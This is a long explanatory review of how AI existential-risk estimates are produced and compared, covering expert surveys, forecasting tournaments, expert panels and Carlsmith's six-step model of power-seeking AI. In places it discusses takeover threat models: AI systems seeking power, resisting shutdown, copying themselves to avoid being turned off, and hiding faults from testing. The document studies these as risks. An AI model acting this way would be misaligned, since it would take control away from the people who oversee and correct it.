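The median estimate of 5% is well below the mean of 16.2%. Five people who answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would produce both figures. If the highest answer rose from 65% to 95%, the mean would rise to 22.2% and the median would not change. The median describes a typical respondent but doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are. The mean gives every respondent's estimate equal weight, so a minority with very high estimates can account for most of it. Neither is the true expert view, and reporting only one of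 them hides how much the experts disagree.

Averages are even more misleading when an estimate has several steps. Take again the three experts whose probabilities for the arrival of superintelligence, and for extinction if it arrives, are (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9). The product of their medians is 25%, but the median of their products is only 9%. Using means doesn't solve the problem, because the product of the means is also 25%, while the mean of the products is about 14%. For means, the difference has a simple formula:

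mean of the products = product of the means + covariance.

The covariance measures whether people who give a high answer to one question tend to give a high answer to the other. Here it is about −0.11, because the expert who thinks superintelligence is most likely also thinks it is safest. If the same answers came in the pairs (0.9, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.1), the covariance would be positive and the mean of the products would be about 36%. Analysts therefore need both answers from the same person. Giving different questions to different respondents, as AI Impacts does for most of its survey to keep it short, can leave analysts without these pairs.

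### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked how strongly people agreed with nine statements.

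The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers rated the statement about turning AI off 1.3 on average, and academics rated it 2.9.

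This is more informative than a list of probabilities, because evidence can bear on whether advanced systems resist being turned off. The two camps' views overlapped, however. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both.

Many respondents did not know the arguments. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests that safety researchers should explain the basics better.

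But the correlation doesn't show that learning the arguments makes people more worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety than people who find the idea implausible. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and they knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine-learning methods.

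### Groups already interested in the risk

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled the people who were coming, mainly leaders in AI safety and related fields. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so the figures include other causes. Respondents also interpreted the question differently. One put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

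Someone who thought the risk was negligible would probably not have made a career of reducing it, or received an invitation. The 25% therefore reflects the beliefs of one professional community. A critic commented online that much of the group came from a single intellectual circle, and that attendees had been given essays written by some of its central members. The organisers accepted that this had some effect but thought it was small, partly because many people had probably answered before reading the essays.

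Like the safety leaders, the ordinary AI researchers in the AI Impacts sample are self-selected, so their estimates can't be assumed to be neutral. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* points out that researchers' choice of career could bias their estimates downwards, since people who expect AI to end in disaster may prefer not to build it.

The Harvard audience in that study was even more clearly self-selected. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people who completed both polls agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same statement.

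Soares, who also co-wrote the study, spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered questions and objections from a moderator and the audience. Afterwards, the mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The median moved further, from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, because people had to pick one of seven ranges and those in the middle were 20 points wide. The options may also have pushed answers up from the start, because everything below 5% shared a single option and the middle option, which an unsure person might naturally choose, was "roughly a coin flip".

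Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This gives some support to Field's idea that unfamiliarity keeps concern down, at least among people curious enough to attend. But newcomers may also be easier to persuade, or some may have felt they should agree with the speaker. The estimates that changed after an hour's discussion were not very stable.

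### Individual statements

The best-known estimates come from individuals. Field cites the two ends of the range, from the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who considers the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI effectively zero, to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. Neither estimate is for a specific time period.

In September 2026, people working at the leading AI companies issued a series of warnings. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving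 systems despite safety risk*. Hubinger's estimate implies a greater danger in the near future because it covers ten years, while Nanda's has no reported time limit.

In 2023, Paul Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, but his more recent statements quoted here give no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Forbes Australia reported that in November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The November statement specifies an outcome and a deadline, but one listener might take "high risk" to mean 10% and another 60%. It is impossible to tell whether his overall probability has risen since 2023.

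Public statements may also differ from private ones. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September warnings, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added in the same post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press. If he is right, published estimates from company staff are lower than their private ones. But his evidence is what colleagues told him, and people who fear AI may be more likely to confide in someone who shares their fear.

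Even a precise probability estimate doesn't show whether the person giving it thinks the catastrophe is avoidable. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes people who think the world can't prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. People in either group may give an estimate of 80%. According to the page, if most of them mean "won't" and everyone hears "can't", high estimates could discourage efforts that would prevent the catastrophe.

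### Asking the models

On 6 November 2026, Kauk put the general version of the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Kauk asked each model for a probability, a 90% confidence interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation, repeating every query five times and averaging the results. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers varied less than those of the human researchers, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points compared with 23.

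If the models were 241 independent experts, this agreement would be impressive: the standard error of their mean would be only

4.6 / √241 ≈ 0.3 percentage points.

But the models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, modified by the training that shapes a model's behavior. The models' figure of 10% is consistent with this, since it falls between the researchers' median and mean. The figure therefore adds very little to the human surveys as evidence about the risk, and someone who asks a chatbot may wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

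Some of the variation is harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million tokens (small chunks of text) to 13.2% at $16. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did, but their estimates were not higher. Longer reasoning barely changed a model's estimate, but the top of its range was 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at the medium one.

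Kauk considers whether more capable models base their answers partly on some knowledge of what they can do. The results fit that idea, but they also fit the more mundane explanation that recent models share more of their training data and methods. The prompt's wording may also have affected the answers. It described four possible causes of catastrophe, with examples such as engineered pathogens and deceptive AI, and the models chose loss of control in 88% of their answers. Such a list might raise a person's estimate, but Kauk used only one prompt, so we can't tell whether it raised the models' estimates. To test more directly where the 10% comes from, Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training and seeing whether it still gives a similar answer.

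## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

People who answer a survey about extinction lose nothing by answering carelessly. On ordinary questions, the organisers of forecasting tournaments discourage this by scoring forecasts and rewarding accuracy. The scores also show who forecasts well. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on political and economic questions whose answers were known within about two years. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, has repeatedly asked superforecasters and specialists about the risk from AI, where nobody can score forecasts in the usual way.

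### Why the usual scoring fails

Many tournaments use the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome. Someone who gives an event a probability of q loses (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't. If the forecaster's real belief is p, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

This is smallest when q = p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. But nobody can collect a prize or pay a penalty after human extinction, so the first term drops out, and the remaining term is smallest when q = 0. A forecaster who cared only about the score would answer 0%, whatever they believed.

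Honest forecasters would still have to wait until 2100 for a result, and they would learn very little from it. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 0.38%, another puts it at 3%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival a 99.62% chance and the second gave it 97%, so the outcome favours the first by a factor of only 1.03. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly argues in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that everyone involved would know survival was weak evidence for either number.

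*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) adds that good short-term stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find. It recommends also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements.

### Reciprocal scoring

The main method of this kind is reciprocal scoring, which *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed for questions that nobody can settle. The organiser recruits people with strong track records, splits them into separate groups, and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If you expect the others to work hard and answer honestly, your best guess at their median is your own best guess at the truth.

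Their example has three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three answers are stable, because once everyone has settled on one, nobody gains by changing alone. But if Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody does, they can win only by doing it too. This assumes that everyone who does the modelling expects the others to reach the same answer. That is doubtful for AI risk, since people who have studied the question for weeks can still differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

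Karger and colleagues also describe a forecaster who cares both about the truth and about the prize. Her best answer is a weighted average:

forecast = (α × her own estimate + π × what she expects others to say) / (α + π),

where α is how much she cares about being right and π is the size of the prize. If she expects others to agree with her, she reports her own estimate. If she believes the risk is 20%, expects the others to say 2%, and gives the two motives equal weight, she reports 11%. Karger and colleagues reply that she has little reason to expect biased answers from people with good records. That is less convincing for extinction, a subject on which those people have no record.

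Other weaknesses have partial remedies. A forecaster might ignore a useful fact because the other team is unlikely to know it, but large teams make this less of a problem. If each member independently has a 10% chance of finding the fact, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time. Organisers can discourage laziness by requiring written reasons, and collusion by keeping the teams anonymous.

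In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions with answers due at the end of that month, such as the number of Covid cases and the price of oil. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to be scored against the real outcomes, against the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or not at all. The two scored groups were about equally accurate in their central forecasts, and both beat the unscored group. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse when the researchers assessed the whole range of outcomes that people had forecast.

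The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting skilled forecasters' answers, can motivate about as much care as rewarding them for predicting events. It can't show that the method works for extinction, because its questions covered only the next few weeks, and skilled forecasters are usually close to the truth on such questions. If skilled forecasters all make the same mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards anyone who predicts that mistake.

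### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI used the method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate and biology. Over four stages, participants discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. They could win money for persuasive arguments and for predicting what others would say. On long-run questions, they gave their own forecast separately from their prediction of other people's, so they did not need to blend the two. However, the reciprocal score did not directly reward their own forecast.

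A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of people died within five years, and extinction meant that the population fell below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these medians for AI-caused catastrophe and extinction.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
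| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice the chance they gave AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, a fifth of the chance they gave AI. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe is crude, but it suggests that they expected about one AI catastrophe in six to end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in fifty. Alexander suggests that this is because an AI could deliberately hunt down the survivors.

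Sceptics in the tournament stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including millions of people in remote places whom an AI would have little reason to pursue. Those more concerned listed many possible weapons and noted that an AI might need to succeed only once. Despite their low risk estimates, the superforecasters agreed with the experts that AI should get the largest share of any extra money for reducing existential risk.

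The gap does not appear to be due only to superforecasters expecting AGI later than the experts do. In a follow-up survey, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, meaning that cheap AI could fully replace human labour or would transform the world as profoundly. Among those who responded, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from 0.225%, and the experts' was 6%, up from 2%, so the groups still differed by a factor of six. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, a factor of just over two.

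A difference in wording may partly explain the rise from 0.225% to 1%. The original question was about extinction caused by AI, whereas the follow-up, as Hadshar quotes it, was about "human extinction" with no cause specified. The superforecasters in the tournament had already put extinction from all causes at 1%.

### Why so few people changed their minds

According to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when they will never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. In line with this, the people most worried about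 AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

That pattern can also arise without bias, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after 2030 can agree with the sceptics about the next few years. People who overestimate how concerned others are have misjudged those others, but this doesn't show that the concern is misplaced.

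The tournament was also a poor setting for persuasion. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions and that he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype. One person had thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect, and McCluskey made headway with him by pointing him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of causation. Another participant, commenting on FRI's announcement, recalled that feedback usually took more than a week and that the team had about a dozen members, mostly identified only by anonymous usernames.

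The groups also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists regard AI as one of the world's most serious problems. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. The 3% and 12% in the table therefore come from about 30 AI experts who were unusually committed to the exercise, and can't represent the whole field.

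People with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted others' forecasts, tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median forecast for the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, but the top fifth included only five experts. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' views, and the superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Their high scores could therefore reflect familiarity with one another's views rather than good judgement about the future.

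### What happened to the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual results on three standard tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

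| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, the four results would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all of them, so the weight of this evidence may be closer to that of one result than of four. The Olympiad result also shows the weakness of reciprocal scoring, because anyone who had predicted the superforecasters' 2.3% exactly would have earned a perfect score for a forecast that turned out badly wrong.

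Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, though the superforecasters were closer. They predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts predicted 0.60 million; the actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters seem to have leaned towards predicting slow change in general, which made them more accurate than the experts on carbon capture but less accurate on AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but no better than simply predicting no change.

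FRI looked for a relationship between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run existential risk, but the correlations were all close to zero. This weakens the argument for trusting the superforecasters' low estimates more because of their track records. It also doesn't support the experts' higher estimates. A forecaster can be wrong about AI progress without being wrong about the danger, since someone might expect superhuman AI next year and still think it will be easy to control.

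The tournament ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimated risk of a catastrophe caused by AI rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later, according to Alexander. But when FRI asked a few of its forecasters again in May 2023, most of them kept their estimates. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

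### Sceptics and worriers work together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried a more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned specialists spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

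The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates said the arguments they had heard were not the reason.

FRI had chosen these people because they disagreed. It found the concerned group through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The size of the gap is therefore not evidence of how divided experts are in general. The project is more useful for understanding why two such groups disagree, and FRI tested four explanations.

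The simplest explanation for the disagreement was that the two sides had not understood each other. FRI found moderate evidence against this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader objected that the sceptics' summary had left out the first point on the concerned group's list, that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right".

The sceptics and the concerned group may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test this, participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics gave little weight to theory and wanted to see real demonstrations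 of this sort, while several years without one would reassure the concerned group.

The reassurance follows from the rules of probability. Consider someone who puts the risk at 20% and thinks METR has an even chance of finding such abilities. If they would raise their estimate to 25% if METR found them, they must lower it to 15% if it didn't. Otherwise, their current estimate should not be 20%.

Even so, FRI expected that answering one of the best cruxes would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 1.2 points. The two groups also tended to choose different cruxes, so a result that changed minds in one group might not change them in the other. The concerned group cared most about progress in making AI systems do what people intend, and the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power. Near-term economic effects,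 which people often argue about, were not good cruxes for either group.

The groups agreed most in their longer-term forecasts. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But when FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

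On this evidence, much of the disagreement is about when things will go wrong. But the thousand-year question covered more kinds of bad outcome as well as a longer period, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from each. Someone who expects AI to make people miserable in 2700 and someone who expects it to kill everyone in 2040 could give similar answers to that question without agreeing about the risk.

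The last explanation was that the groups saw the world differently. The sceptics started from the world's usually slow pace of change, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, the same comparison that dominated Freitas-Groff's base rates. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several logical steps. One commenter suspected this group of special pleading, unless its members reason the same way about other subjects. Another thought that anyone predicting a break with the past has to rely on theory, since the evidence can't come from history. Both comments fit what FRI observed, and a similar project on another contested forecast could help distinguish between them.

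### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since 2025, FRI has surveyed a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes a group of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people in the technology industry. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys. The panel is much larger than the XPT's group of AI experts, and because the same people answer repeatedly, FRI can see whether they change their minds.

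Experts and superforecasters have moved closer together, at least on AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeats a question from nine months earlier about how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. Months of debate in 2022 had produced no comparable convergence, though the size of AI's impact is a different and less contentious question than its danger.

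The same survey, in April and May 2026, asked about AGI. FRI defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median date was 2047.

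These dates are easy to misquote because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century. Multiplying the medians is only approximate, but it puts the experts' probability of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, not 50%.

The panel may still be underestimating the pace of progress. FRI asked the experts to forecast the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, but on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

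### LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe

In its next survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about AI-related global catastrophes, using the same threshold as the XPT, and about smaller accidents, cybercrime and the decline of democracy. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

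| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

The fivefold difference by 2100 may not be due to speed alone. Karger and colleagues give an example from the pandemic. Forecasters who believe that masks save lives might still predict more deaths in a world with a mask mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when an epidemic is severe. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress might also have weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries. If so, slowing AI down would reduce the risk by less than the table suggests.

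The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of global catastrophe this century to AI in the rapid scenario, and about 30% in the slow one. These shares depend partly on what people count as related to AI. Some panellists thought AI was becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate.

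FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives experts' forecasts that don't assume a scenario, which are 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had said 0.35% and 5%. The two panels contain different people, and effective altruists were heavily represented in the first, so the lower 2050 figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The 2030 figures would be further apart if nothing had changed, since the newer one covers only about half as many years.

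All of LEAP's figures are for mass death, not for extinction or disempowerment. In the XPT, the median forecasts for extinction by 2100 were between a sixth and a quarter of those for catastrophe. Applying that ratio to LEAP's 10% would suggest an extinction risk of around 2% if progress is rapid, but this assumes that the two groups agree on how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction.

Figures from other panels can look far more alarming because the threshold for catastrophe is lower. The MIT AI Risk Initiative consulted 272 experts by the Delphi method, and they judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to be more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. But IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains that a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would qualify. A threshold of a tenth of the world's population would require about 800 million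 deaths.

In September 2026, FRI launched a dashboard on which several leading AI models forecast catastrophic risks and update their figures almost in real time. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that the next task is to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of questions. On extinction, the models face the same difficulty as the superforecasters did in 2022, because their track records come from questions whose answers could be checked.

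## Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

Most forecasters in the tournaments gave a single probability for the outcome and then explained it. Forecasters can instead use a conjunctive model, in which they list the steps that would have to happen before a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. The main attraction of this method is that people who disagree about the total can see which steps they disagree about.

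The best-known model of this kind comes from Open Philanthropy, which also funded FRI's adversarial collaboration. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the chance that by 2070 people will permanently lose power to AI systems that seek it in ways nobody intended. He leaves out other dangers, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people.

### Carlsmith's six steps

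Carlsmith considers what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand with reasonable accuracy how gaining power over people would affect those plans. An APS system need not be an AGI, since it could be useless at most jobs.

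He expects such systems to seek power because of instrumental convergence, since power helps with almost any goal.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
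| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith found the third step hard to judge. He thought it would be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and ordinary testing should expose many faults unless the system hides them.

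A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first, so step 4 happens only if the world fails to learn enough from them. He still put it at 65%, because he thought many organisations would be able to use APS systems, some would be careless, and the rest would feel pressure to keep up. He gave step 5 only 40%, because losing a trillion dollars is very different from losing control of the future.

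The result is not very stable. When Carlsmith used low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. He also worried that most people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but the updated report still has the original figures for the steps, so readers can't tell which ones changed.

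Treating the first two steps as certain would nearly double the total. Someone who thinks that APS systems already exist or soon will, and that companies obviously want them, can divide 5.1% by 52% and get about 10%, keeping the estimates for the later steps the same. Those estimates might change too, since there is less time to make systems safe if they arrive early.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

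Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review a draft and estimate the same steps. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) collects twelve of these reviews, along with later forecasts from 21 superforecasters. The reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The table shows the ten reviewers who estimated at least the first five steps. The overall estimates are the reviewers' own and may not equal the product of their estimates for each step.

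| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
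| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

The other two did not estimate every step separately. Nate Soares merged the later steps and reached at least 77%, while an anonymous computer scientist skipped step 3 and gave less than 0.001%.

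On a logarithmic scale, step 3, the difficulty of building systems that don't seek power, accounts for nearly half of the variation in the products of these ten rows, and step 5, permanent disempowerment, accounts for more than a third. This is mostly due to Thorstad, who wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all and doubted that people would lose it permanently. Without his estimates, steps 1, 3 and 5 each account for about a quarter. The product of Kokotajlo's estimates is more than a hundred times Garfinkel's, although the two differ by at most a factor of five on any step.

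People can also reach the same total for opposite reasons. Wallace and the software engineer both ended up at 2%. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 but very dangerous if they came and proved hard to make safe. The engineer thought they were almost certain to be feasible, and hard to make safe, but expected early accidents to prompt an effective response. News of a breakthrough in AI capabilities should therefore worry Wallace much more than the engineer.

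The superforecasters gave their final answers in May 2023. Their medians for the first three steps were 80%, 90% and 58%, all higher than Carlsmith's. These multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. For the last three steps they gave 25%, 5% and 40%, all much lower than his. Their median for the whole sequence was 1%. They accepted more of the technical argument than he did, and mainly doubted that the failures would escalate.

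Some of the disagreement about the last step is over what counts as a catastrophe rather than what will happen. Aschenbrenner gave this step only a 50% probability, partly because he thought such systems' values might be just slightly wrong, or even better than ours.

### Replacing each number with a range

Each of these estimates is a single number, though few people would claim to know that step 3 has a probability of 40% rather than 20% or 60%. Allowing for that uncertainty changes the typical result much more than the average.

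A forecaster might think that a catastrophe needs only two independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four equally likely totals are then 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%, the same as the total from using 50% for each step. The median is lower because the total is high only when both steps have the higher probability.

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built an interactive model based on Carlsmith's report. Users set the six probabilities with sliders or choose a reviewer's answers, and they can replace each number with a distribution. Widening the distributions around Carlsmith's own figures lowers the median probability of catastrophe from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changes the mean.

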